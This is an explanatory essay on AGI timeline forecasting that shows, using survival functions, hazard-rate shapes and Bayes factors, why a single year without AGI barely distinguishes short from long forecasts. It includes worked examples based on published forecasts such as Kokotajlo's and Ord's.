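# How little a year without AGI shifts an AI timeline distribution

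## Timeline distributions, yearly chances and likelihood ratios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and amateur forecasters have published many "AI timelines", or estimates of when AGI will arrive. These estimates differ by decades, but the chances they imply of AGI arriving in any single year tend to be much closer together. This makes it hard to tell from one year's outcome which estimate is better.

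Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 5 years and someone who thinks the same of 25 years will both say that it probably won't arrive in the next twelve months. Anyone whose halfway point is more than a year away must give the coming year a chance below 50%. If the year passes without AGI, both predictions will have been right.

People with very different AGI timelines can still expect the same outcome for a given year. In January 2026 Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, put the chance of AGI that year at 10% and called for a global treaty against superintelligent AI on that basis. A commenter in the discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, and the chance in 2026 at "virtually zero". Colbourn's figure for one year is over a thousand times the commenter's figure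 for ten, but both expected 2026 to end without AGI.

Some disagreement about dates comes from different definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight common definitions, ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct, because the first means that a capability exists somewhere and the second means that it has changed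 the economy. Vague definitions also leave room for dispute over whether AGI has already arrived. Still, Sarma and colleagues find that people who share a definition, training and data often reach very different dates. Suppose, then, that the 5-year and 25-year forecasters agree on what AGI is and differ only about when it will come.

### The terms of a forecast

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to AGI's possible arrival dates, including "never". A coarse one might be a 10% chance that AGI arrives in the first year from now, 10% in the second, 30% in years three to ten, 40% later and 10% never.

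The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. In the example it is ten years away, since 10 + 10 + 30 = 50. Most people who say "a two-year timeline" probably mean the median, according to *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*. Even a small chance of "never" makes the average arrival date infinite or undefined, while the median stays finite.

The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that AGI has not arrived after t years. The name comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Here, a world without AGI is the thing that lasts. For the forecaster in the example, S(1) = 0.9, S(2) = 0.8 and S(10) = 0.5.

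Conditioning means removing the dates that have passed without AGI and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. After one year without AGI, 90% of the forecaster's original probability is left. The 30% on years three to ten becomes 30/90, or 33%, and the 10% on "never" becomes 11%. This follows the standard definition of conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives it as the probability that two things are both true, divided by the probability of the one already known. The remaining probabilities keep their proportions to one another because the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not come. A real year also brings other news, such as new models and test results, which can move a forecast much further in either direction.

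The hazard rate is the rate at which AGI arrives at a given time, given that it has not arrived before. Over one year, it is roughly the chance that AGI arrives that year, given that it had not arrived by the start. The forecaster above originally put 10% on the second year. If that year begins without AGI, the chance becomes 10/90, or 11%, without any change of mind. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on why things that have lasted long often last longer still, defines the hazard rate exactly as f(t)/S(t). For AGI, f(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and S(t) is the probability that it has not arrived by then. The rate differs slightly from the yearly chance because it applies at every moment to the probability still left. For instance, a steady rate of 0.2 a year gives an 18% chance over the year.

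A forecast can be expressed as either a survival probability or a hazard rate. The survival probability S(t) equals e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve up to time t, so the hazard at all times determines the whole distribution, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* explains.

The remaining median is the number of years from now to the median arrival date, given that AGI has not yet arrived. To find it on a graph, Ord starts on the survival curve at the present moment and follows it until its height has halved. For the example forecaster, S is 0.8 after two years without AGI and falls to 0.4 somewhat after year ten, so the remaining median is a little over eight years.

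### Why the median does not settle next year's chance

A median fixes only one point on the survival curve. Someone whose median is 5 years away might put nearly all of the first 50% in the next few months or all of it in the fifth year, so their chance of AGI in the coming year could be anything from zero to just under 50%.

Research on AI agents shows how large the effect can be in practice. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person takes to do them, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) reports that two standard curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. The corresponding quantity for AGI is the date by which it has a 1% chance of having arrived,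 and a forecaster who gives only a median says almost nothing about that date.

For AI agents, we can use data to find out which shape is right. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant hazard rate as the natural default because it was the simplest option and fit the data reasonably well. He gave it up after Gus Hamilton analysed the same kind of data and found that the hazard rate fell over the course of a task for every AI model. Hamilton had results from many tasks, but AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can fit a curve to its past arrivals and the choice of shape has to rest on argument.

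Forecasters have not settled on a family of distributions for AGI timelines. In the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family*, people proposed the log-normal, the log-logistic, several relatives of the gamma and mixtures of these. One participant argued that the chance of AGI grows with the available computing power, and gave the example of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. On those numbers, someone who reached 2030 without AGI would put the chance of it arriving in the next five years at 44%, and someone who reached 2035 without it would put that chance at 98%. Another participant objected that nobody knows the growth rate well enough to be so sure of 2040, and that forecasters should average over many possible rates. The two participants disagree mainly about how precisely anyone can know what AGI requires.

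### Two forecasters and three shapes

The short forecaster is a hypothetical, simplified person whose median is 5 years away, and the long forecaster is another whose median is 25 years away. Either could hold any of the following three views about how the hazard rate changes, where m is the median in years and t is the number of years from now.

Under a *constant hazard*, the survival probability is S(t) = 2^(-t/m). This suits a forecaster who has no sense of AGI getting closer, perhaps because it depends on an insight that someone could have in any year and outsiders can't tell whether that insight is near. Each year carries the same chance of AGI, provided that it has not yet arrived, so the survival probability halves every m years. For the short forecaster it is 50% after 5 years and 25% after 10. Ord calls this distribution memoryless, meaning that the time already elapsed has no bearing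 on the time remaining, as with the decay of a radioactive atom.

The *rising hazard* distribution, S(t) = 2^(-(t/m)^3), suits a forecaster who believes in steady progress towards a known threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power. AGI is very unlikely to arrive while the threshold is far off and becomes likely as the threshold approaches. The formula is a Weibull distribution, a standard family in which a number k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant at k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Here k = 3, so the hazard grows with the square of the elapsed time. The choice of 3 is somewhat arbitrary. The hazard also starts from zero today, so the formula poorly describes the views of someone who suspects that the threshold may be only months away.

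*Falling hazard*, S(t) = m/(m+t), suits a forecaster who is unsure how hard AGI is to build. AGI should come soon if it is fairly easy but may take a century if it is very hard, so each year without it makes the hard case more credible. Ord works through a version in which the true hazard rate is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. The survival probability then eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as m/(m+t) does.

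Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains that Tom Davidson's 2021 framework treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with the same probability of success every time. If Davidson knew that probability, the hazard would be constant. Because he has to estimate it from the failures so far, the chance he gives to the next year falls with each year that passes without AGI.

The table sets the shapes side by side. Its last three columns hold for any median.

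| Shape | S(t) | Hazard rate at time t | S at half the median | S at the median | S at twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2^(-t/m) | (ln 2)/m | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Rising | 2^(-(t/m)^3) | 3(ln 2)t²/m³ | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Falling | m/(m+t) | 1/(m+t) | 67% | 50% | 33% |

All three curves cross at the median and differ on either side of it. The short forecaster, whose median is 5 years in every case, is nearly certain that AGI will come within 10 years with a rising hazard, but gives it only a two-in-three chance with a falling one. The same forecaster's chance of AGI within twelve months is 13% with a constant hazard, 17% with a falling one and only about 0.5% with a rising one.

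None of the three formulas gives any probability to AGI never arriving, since S(t) shrinks towards zero in each. The falling shape comes closest, with 9% of its probability still left after ten times the median. Real forecasts usually don't match any of the three exactly. One contributor to the *What's a good probability distribution family* thread describes a distribution with a median around 2030, a slightly earlier peak and a long tail afterwards. The hazard in such a distribution typically rises at first and falls later.

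### Bayes' rule in odds form

Conditioning tells one forecaster what to expect next. A listener who has heard two forecasters and has to decide how far to trust each of them needs Bayes' rule, which in its most convenient form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are one probability divided by another. If there are only two possibilities, odds of 4 to 1 mean that one has a probability of 80% and the other 20%. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

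*Bayes' rule*, from Arbital's online guide to mathematics, gives an example in which one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, is collecting you from the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A car honks at you. Betty is four times as likely to honk as Andrew, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 1 for Betty. The car is blue, and Andrew is twice as likely to take the blue car, so the ratio is 1/2 and the odds fall to 2 to 1. The car was also already waiting when you came out, which is twice as likely with Betty, so the odds return to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that Betty is driving. You can multiply the three ratios because the honk, the colour and the arrival time are independent once you know who is driving.

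Suppose you instead notice that the driver has a phone, and that Betty carries hers on 99 trips out of 100 and Andrew carries his on 97. The likelihood ratio is 99/97, or about 1.02, so if the odds were even before, the probability that Betty is driving rises to 50.5%. A phone was almost certain under both hypotheses, so seeing one is hardly evidence for either.

The rule compares only the hypotheses someone puts into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general form for any two rival hypotheses, whether or not they cover all the possibilities. Odds of 4 to 1 for Betty over Andrew therefore don't rule out that a neighbour has borrowed the car. Anyone who wants to include that possibility has to estimate how likely the neighbour would have been to honk.

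## How many years without AGI it takes to tell two forecasts apart

A hypothetical judge with no opinion about when AGI will come has to decide how far to trust the short forecaster, whose median is 5 years away, and the long forecaster, whose median is 25 years away. The judge starts with 50% on each and checks at the end of every year whether AGI has arrived. The forecasters may revise their dates as time passes, and may eventually agree, but the judge scores the forecasts they made at the start.

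### What one year is worth

Let p_short be the short forecaster's chance of AGI arriving this year and p_long the long forecaster's. Their probabilities for a year without AGI are then 1 - p_short and 1 - p_long. If the year does pass without AGI, the likelihood ratio in favour of the long forecaster is

(1 - p_long) / (1 - p_short)

With a constant hazard, the long forecaster's probability of no AGI this year is 2^(-1/25), or 97.3%, and the short forecaster's is 2^(-1/5), or 87.1%. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.12, so a year without AGI moves the judge's odds from 1:1 to 1.12:1 and raises the judge's trust in the long forecaster from 50% to 52.8%.

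A judge who had started with 80% on the short forecaster would use the same ratio and end the year with 78%. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a review of how statisticians weigh rival hypotheses, treat this multiplier as the measure of the evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge's starting opinion. They call it the Bayes factor, and it equals the likelihood ratio whenever each hypothesis assigns definite probabilities to the outcomes, as the two forecasts do.

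Alan Turing had to add up many pieces of weak evidence in his codebreaking work during the Second World War, so he introduced a unit for them, the deciban. Good (1979), who was Turing's statistical assistant, describes this in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10:1 is ten decibans. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can sense. One year without AGI provides 0.48 decibans.

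If AGI does arrive during the year, the judge gets 6.8 decibans of evidence, 14 times as much as from a year without AGI. The short forecaster gave AGI a 12.9% chance of arriving that year and the long forecaster gave it 2.7%, so the ratio is 4.7 to 1 in favour of the short forecaster. The judge's trust in the short forecaster rises from 50% to 83%.

The two outcomes have to be lopsided in this way. According to Good, Turing noticed that the Bayes factor against a true hypothesis averages exactly 1. If the short forecaster's probabilities are correct, the judge has an 87.1% chance of multiplying the odds against the short forecaster by 1.117 and a 12.9% chance of multiplying them by 0.211 (about 1/4.7). The average is 0.871 × 1.117 + 0.129 × 0.211 = 1. A very likely outcome can't have a factor far above 1, because the average would then exceed 1.

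Turing also calculated in advance how much evidence a procedure would yield on average, to see whether it was worth carrying out. A judge who does the same for a year of waiting will find it a poor way to choose between the two forecasters. The year will yield, on average, 0.28 decibans in favour of the long forecaster if that forecaster is right, and 0.45 decibans in favour of the short forecaster if that one is right. The second average favours the short forecaster only because of the small chance that AGI arrives, since a year without AGI counts slightly against the short forecaster even if the short forecaster is right.

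### Records of correct "not this year" forecasts

People who doubt that AGI is close can build up long records of correct predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and pointed out that AGI had not arrived that year despite forecasts by Elon Musk and others. He also predicted that it would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. If few people do disagree, few would lose credibility when the prediction came true.

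Even people who worry a lot about AI often make much the same prediction for the coming year as sceptics do. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year an AI would be better than the world's leading expert in any field at pursuing ambitious long-term goals. She wrote that "most likely nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026, because she had seen people assume that anyone with her worries must expect catastrophe at any moment. If 2026 ends without such an AI, a sceptic who gave it no chance will have assigned that outcome 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times the probability she did.

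Counting correct predictions can make the two forecasts look further apart than they are. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so someone who says "not this year" every year will be wrong at most once, however little they know about AI. If it arrives in the twentieth year, that person will have been right 19 times out of 20 but will have missed AGI's arrival. The short forecaster also thinks each year will probably pass without AGI, and so will have the same record.

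To separate the two forecasters, the judge has to look at their probabilities. The logarithmic score, a standard method, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened each year. With natural logarithms and a constant hazard, the long forecaster loses 0.028 points for each year without AGI and the short forecaster loses 0.139. Kass and Raftery show that the gap between two such totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so the gap and the likelihood ratio are the same measure on different scales. They point out that this reading doesn't require either hypothesis to be true, so the judge can conclude that the long forecaster has predicted better so far without believing that AGI is 25 years away.

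### When one year's ratio must be close to one

The case for ignoring a single year without AGI runs as follows.

1. The judge learns only that AGI did not arrive this year.
2. Both forecasters gave a probability for that outcome in advance, using the same definition of AGI.
3. Both probabilities were high.
4. The ratio of two high probabilities is close to one.
5. A ratio close to one barely changes the judge's odds.

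Therefore the year barely changes the judge's odds.

In practice, a judge learns much more in a year than whether AGI arrived. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one forecaster came to think very early dates less likely. The forecaster had considered unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and had not seen it. Most of the forecaster's remaining scenarios for fully automated AI research before 2028 involved a large breakthrough. This reasoning relied on the pace of progress, not on the absence of automated research in 2025.

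In 2026, by contrast, some AI progress appeared faster than forecast. In January, Cotra had forecast that by December the best AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from just under five hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Cotra later decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but then found the case more ambiguous when she looked closer.

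News of this kind can easily outweigh the evidence from a year without AGI. If the year's news is 12% more probable on the short forecaster's view than on the long forecaster's, it cancels that evidence entirely. The argument therefore covers only the absence of AGI, and a judge who has followed the year's research will have other likelihood ratios to multiply in.

The requirement that both forecasters commit themselves in advance is easier to meet, but it excludes some public predictions. Someone who says only that AGI is "close" hasn't given a probability that the judge can compare with the other forecaster's. Two people who define AGI differently may also disagree about whether it has arrived.

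The argument is too loose about what counts as a high probability. Two forecasters can both think a year without AGI is more likely than not, with one giving it a 51% chance and the other 99%. Such a year would then multiply the odds of the second forecast over the first by 1.94, so the conclusion doesn't follow just because both expect the same outcome.

How high the ratio can go depends on the short forecaster. The long forecaster's probability of no AGI can't exceed 1, so

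(1 - p_long) / (1 - p_short) ≤ 1 / (1 - p_short)

The ratio reaches this limit only if the long forecaster was certain that AGI would not arrive. The next table gives the limit for several values of p_short, and the highest probability that a judge who started at 50:50 could then give to the long forecaster being right.

| Short forecaster's chance of AGI this year | Highest possible ratio | Judge's highest possible trust in the long forecaster |
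|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 51.3% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 83.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 90.9% |

In the constant-hazard example, the limit is 1/0.871, or 1.15. The actual ratio of 1.12 is close to that, so replacing the long forecaster with someone who is sure that AGI is impossible would make almost no difference to the judge. Likewise, if 2026 ends without AGI, the commenter who put the chance at virtually zero gains a ratio of only 1.11 over Colbourn, who put it at 10%.

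If the short forecaster gives the year a small chance of AGI, the ratio must be close to one. If the chance is large, the ratio also depends on the other forecast. Two forecasters who gave the year a 50% and a 48% chance would produce a ratio of only 1.04, because they barely disagree about that year. The argument fails when one forecaster gives the year a large chance and the other a small one, and some published forecasts put a large share of their probability on 2027.

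### Multiplying the years

A judge who waits for more than one year can multiply the yearly ratios. After a first year without AGI, the relevant figure for the second year is the chance that it too passes without AGI, given that the first one did. For either forecaster this is S(2)/S(1). Multiplying it by the first year's S(1) gives S(2), because the S(1) cancels. The same happens in every later year, so after t years without AGI the combined ratio is

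S_long(t) / S_short(t)

We can multiply the years' ratios even if the years aren't independent, because each year's probability already takes the earlier years into account. In the airport example, the honk, the colour and the arrival time did have to be independent.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) presents the same multiplication as a way to test a weather forecaster. A sceptic starts with $1, bets at the forecaster's odds, and stakes all their money on each bet. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the sceptic should on average still have $1, so a sceptic who has $1,000 after a year or two has convincing evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

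Someone could start with $1 and bet against the short forecaster at that forecaster's odds, each year dividing all the money between AGI and no AGI according to the long forecaster's probabilities. With constant hazards, the $1 would become $1.12 after one year without AGI, $3.03 after ten and $9.19 after twenty. If AGI arrived in the first year, 21 cents would be left. Each amount, in dollars, equals the likelihood ratio in the long forecaster's favour. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) shows that the money and the likelihood ratio are equal in general.

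The paper also sets out what it calls Ville's principle. For any event with a probability of α or less, there is a bet that multiplies the stake by at least 1/α if the event happens. According to the short forecaster, the event "no AGI for t years" has a probability of S_short(t). A bettor who puts the whole dollar on it at fair odds will have 1/S_short(t) dollars if it happens. No forecast, however sceptical, can do better than this from the same event:

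S_long(t) / S_short(t) ≤ 1 / S_short(t)

At the short forecaster's median, S_short is 0.5, so the absence of AGI is evidence of at most 2:1 against that forecaster. At their 90th percentile, the date by which they were 90% sure that AGI would have arrived, it is at most 10:1. Both limits hold for every shape of distribution. Suppose someone says in 2026 that their median is 2031, and 2031 ends without AGI. A judge who began at 50:50 between this person and any rival can be at most 67% confident in the rival from the absence of AGI alone. The forecaster put half of their probability on dates after the median, so it is a mistake to treat the median as a deadline, as people often do.

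Forecasters who give some probability to AGI never arriving claim less, which permanently limits how strongly years without AGI can count against them. If they give "never" a 10% chance, S(t) can't fall below 0.1, so no number of years without AGI can produce evidence stronger than 10:1 against them. At 20%, the limit is 5:1.

The forecaster who does better of the two may still deserve less trust than someone the judge left out of the comparison. Suppose there is a third forecaster, with a constant hazard and a median 100 years away, and the judge starts by trusting all three equally. After ten years without AGI, the judge's trust is 13% in the short forecaster, 39% in the long forecaster and 48% in the third. The judge now trusts the long forecaster three times as much as the short one, but trusts the third most. Among forecasters with constant hazards, years without AGI always favour the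 one with the latest median, and they would favour someone who says "never" even more.

### How long 10:1 takes with constant hazards

With a constant hazard rate h, the survival probability is e^(-ht). Dividing the long forecaster's by the short forecaster's gives a combined ratio of e^((h_short - h_long)t). To find when it reaches K:1, set it equal to K and take logarithms:

t = ln K / (h_short - h_long)

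The short forecaster's hazard rate is (ln 2)/5, or 0.139 a year, and the long forecaster's is (ln 2)/25, or 0.028. Each year without AGI adds the difference, 0.111, to the log of the likelihood ratio in favor of the long forecast. The ratio reaches 10:1 when its log reaches ln 10, or 2.303, which takes 20.8 years. It reaches 20:1 after 27 years.

The wait depends much more on the short forecaster than on the long one. If the long forecaster were certain that AGI would never come, reaching 10:1 would still take 16.6 years. With the original long forecast, it would take 7.2 years if the short forecaster's median were 2 years instead of 5, and 55 years if it were 10.

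The 10:1 and 20:1 thresholds come from statistical convention. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors of different sizes, and Kass and Raftery proposed a slightly stricter set. The table gives the ratio at which each label begins and how long the judge would have to wait to reach it if the hazards were constant.

| Ratio | Label that begins here | Years without AGI |
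|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | "Positive" (Kass and Raftery) | 9.9 |
| 3.2:1 | "Substantial" (Jeffreys) | 10.5 |
| 10:1 | "Strong" (Jeffreys) | 20.8 |
| 20:1 | "Strong" (Kass and Raftery) | 27.0 |
| 100:1 | "Decisive" (Jeffreys) | 41.5 |
| 150:1 | "Very strong" (Kass and Raftery) | 45.2 |

Both scales describe evidence that falls below their first label as "not worth more than a bare mention". On either scale, almost a decade could pass without AGI before the evidence favored one forecaster over the other by more than that.

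Kass and Raftery call such categories a rough description of the standards scientists apply, and say the right standard may depend on the context. They cite the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should convict someone only if it makes the odds of guilt at least 1,000 to 1. Someone who started at even odds between the two forecasters would need to see 62 years without AGI to meet that standard.

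The labels also leave out the judge's starting point. A judge who began 90% confident in the short forecaster would need almost 20 years without AGI to become undecided. A judge who began at 3:1 in favour of the long forecaster would need about 11 years to reach 10:1.

There is a good chance that AGI will arrive before the evidence gets this far. If the long forecaster's probabilities are right, there is a 56% chance of going 20.8 years without AGI, which would give a ratio of 10:1, and a 47% chance of going 27 years, which would give 20:1. So even then, it is slightly more likely than not that the judge never sees 20:1. If the short forecaster is right, there is only a 5.6% chance of going 20.8 years without AGI, so the judge would rarely reach 10:1 in favor of the wrong forecaster.

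AGI's arrival would also be evidence about whose timeline to trust, though by then the question would matter much less in practice. Each year without AGI multiplies the odds in favour of the long forecaster by 1.12, and the year of arrival divides them by 4.7, so it takes 14 years without AGI to balance one arrival. If AGI comes in the fifteenth year, the judge is back at even odds. If it comes in the twenty-first year, the odds fall from 9.2:1 to 1.9:1, still in favour of the long forecaster.

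### Why the weakest first year can lead to the quickest verdict

The results so far assume constant hazards. With the other two shapes the medians stay at 5 and 25 years, but the evidence builds up very differently. The table gives the combined ratio in favour of the long forecaster when both forecasters have the same shape.

| Shape | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Reaches 10:1 |
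|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1.006 | 1.99 | 245 | over 10^19 | after 7.5 years |
| Constant | 1.12 | 1.74 | 3.03 | 9.19 | after 20.8 years |
| Falling | 1.15 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | never |

After one year without AGI, the evidence against the short forecaster is strongest with a falling hazard and almost zero with a rising one. By the fifth year the order has reversed, although all three ratios are still below 2:1, the limit at the short forecaster's median. After ten years, the evidence is overwhelming in the rising case but only 2:1 in the falling case.

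With a rising hazard, the short forecaster gives AGI only about a 0.5% chance of arriving in the first year, so a first year without it is almost no evidence against the forecast. But that forecaster puts 80% of their probability between three and eight years from now, and only 0.4% beyond ten. The sixth year without AGI contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.65, and the tenth contributes 4.4. Believing in a known threshold makes the forecaster confident that AGI is not quite here yet, which makes the early years uninformative, and also that it will arrive soon afterwards, which makes the later years decisive.

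A judge in this situation is also likely to get an answer before AGI arrives. If the long forecaster is right, the judge has a 98% chance of reaching a ratio of 10 to 1, compared with 56% for constant hazards. If AGI arrives in the first year, which both forecasters thought extremely unlikely, the ratio is about 125 to 1 in favour of the short forecaster.

The exact timing depends on the exponent of 3 in the rising-hazard formula, which is somewhat arbitrary. With an exponent of 2, the hazard grows in proportion to the elapsed time instead of its square. The first year's ratio is then 1.03, and reaching 10:1 takes 9.3 years, which is still less than half the time it takes with constant hazards.

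With a falling hazard, the short forecaster takes the biggest risk at the start, giving AGI a 17% chance in the first year against the long forecaster's 4%. After that, each year without AGI makes both of them think that AGI is harder to build, and their yearly chances draw closer together. The twenty-first year contributes a ratio of only 1.02. The combined ratio works out as

5 × (5 + t) / (25 + t)

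which gets closer and closer to 5 without reaching it. In general the ceiling is the long median divided by the short one. It takes 25 years to reach 3:1, 75 years to reach 4:1 and a century to reach 4.2:1. The short forecaster always allowed for the possibility that AGI is very hard, so a long wait doesn't contradict what they said.

These results hold only if the judge keeps the original forecasts. Suppose the short forecaster has a rising hazard and announces every January that AGI is about 5 years away, with almost no chance of it in the next twelve months, while the long forecaster also starts afresh each January, with a median of 25 years. If the judge scores each new forecast only on its first year, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.006 a year and reaches just 1.12 after 20 years without AGI. If the judge instead scores only the first announcement over those 20 years, the short forecaster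 is clearly wrong. Testing such a forecast requires a dated record of the whole distribution, because its main claim is about years five to ten, and the forecaster replaces it before those years arrive.

A year without AGI can favour the forecaster with the *earlier* median if the two forecasts have different shapes. For example, the short forecaster's hazard might rise over time while the long forecaster's falls. The short forecaster expects AGI soon but is nearly certain it won't arrive this year, while the long forecaster is unsure how hard AGI is and gives this year a 4% chance. If the year passes without AGI, the ratio is 1.03 in favour of the short forecaster. By the end of the third year, the combined ratio favours the long forecaster, and after ten years it does so by 183:1.

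If the short forecaster has the falling hazard and the long forecaster the rising one, the evidence at first favours the long forecaster, by a ratio that peaks at about 3.6:1 after 18 years. The ratio then declines because the long forecaster was confident that AGI would arrive around year 25, so each further year without it counts more heavily against that forecast than against the vaguer one. After about 36 years the evidence starts to favour the short forecaster, who was never very sure of a date that is by then three decades past.

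## How far a year without AGI moves a forecaster's own dates

If a year passes without AGI and a forecaster takes nothing else into account, conditioning the old distribution on that fact gives the whole new forecast, including the new median.

Let p be the percentage chance the forecaster gave AGI of arriving in that year. Ruling out that year leaves 100 - p percentage points of the old distribution, and half of them, (100 - p)/2, fall after the new median. The old distribution therefore has 50 + p/2 points before that date, so the new median is the old (50 + p/2)th percentile.

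After a year without AGI, the median of a forecaster who gave that year a 2% chance of AGI moves to the 51st percentile of their old distribution. For a forecaster who gave it 10%, the median moves to the old 55th percentile, and for one who gave it 40%, only to the old 70th. If the forecaster gave the year a p% chance, the new 10th percentile is the old (10 + 0.9p)th and the new 90th is the old (90 + 0.1p)th.

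The rule also covers several years at once if p is their total probability. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, and the years that have passed without AGI had a total probability above 60%, the rule puts the new median past the 80th percentile of the original distribution, where there are no dates. The forecaster then has no median date and thinks AGI will probably never arrive.

### How fast the median date slips

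To turn percentiles into years, we need to know how thickly the forecaster spread probability around the median. Let M be the median date for a forecaster who has already waited s years. By definition, S(M) = S(s)/2. If the wait grows slightly, both sides must fall by the same amount. S falls at a rate equal to the probability density f, so

f(M) × (rate at which M moves) = f(s)/2

The hazard rate h is f/S. Dividing the left side by S(M) and the right side by S(s)/2, which are equal, gives

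rate at which M moves = h(s) / h(M)

As years pass without AGI, a forecaster's median date moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median, where the hazard is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median moves a year later for each year without AGI if the two hazards are equal, and barely moves if the current hazard is far lower.

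The table applies this to the short forecaster, whose median starts 5 years away.

| Shape | Slip in the first year | Remaining median after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5 days | 4.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |
| Constant | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Falling | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years | 15 years |

With a rising hazard, the median date after s years without AGI is the cube root of (m³ + s³), where m is the original median. If m is 5 years, the first year moves the median to 5.013, a slip of about 5 days. With an exponent of 2 instead of 3, the slip would be about five weeks. With a falling hazard, the median date after s years is m + 2s, so each year of waiting moves it two years later, however long the wait has been.

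With a constant hazard, a year without AGI moves both the long and the short forecaster's dates one year later. With a falling hazard, both move two years later. With a rising hazard, the long forecaster's date moves about five hours later. How far a year without AGI should move someone's dates therefore depends much more on the shape of their distribution than on how soon they expect AGI.

### Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026

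Published forecasts rarely follow a formula, but the percentile rule needs only a few numbers. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) described the then-current forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030. He gave a 10% chance to the coming year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away.

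The distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

If the year passes without such an AI, Kokotajlo's new median is his old 55th percentile. He put 35 percentage points on the next presidential term, or just under 9 a year, so moving 5 points takes nearly seven months. It may take somewhat longer, because his distribution peaks in 2028 and is probably thinner after 2030 than before it. The year alone therefore moves his median roughly half a year later, so a median that was four years away at the start of the year is about three and a half years away at the end.

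A year without AGI should move the median of a distribution like Kokotajlo's about half a year later. He gave the year just after his median about as much probability, p percentage points, as the year that has passed. Ruling out the past year removes p points from before the median, so the median has to move past p/2 points to split the remaining probability evenly. The year after the old median holds about p points, so the median moves about half a year.

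The ends of the distribution move further. The new 10th percentile is the old 19th, so it moves from early 2027 to about early 2028. The new 90th percentile is the old 91st, a shift of only one point, but Kokotajlo had spread just 14 points over the 14 or so years before the old 90th percentile, and a point that far out covers more than a year.

Ord also forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives in the first three years, 20% in the first five, and 10% that it takes more than a century. If he spread the first 10% evenly over the three years, a year without such AI would move his median to his old 52nd percentile. That is about five months later, using his average probability per year between 2031 and 2038. His median is three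 times as far off as Kokotajlo's but would move by about the same amount.

### Why a quiet year can lower one chance and raise another

Conditioning on a year without AGI also changes Kokotajlo's figures for the presidential terms. The chance that AGI arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, falls from 28% to 20%, because 18 of the original 28 points remain, out of a new total of 90. Spread evenly over the 22 months left in the term, those 18 points make the chance for the next twelve months about 11%, slightly higher than the 10% he gave the year before.

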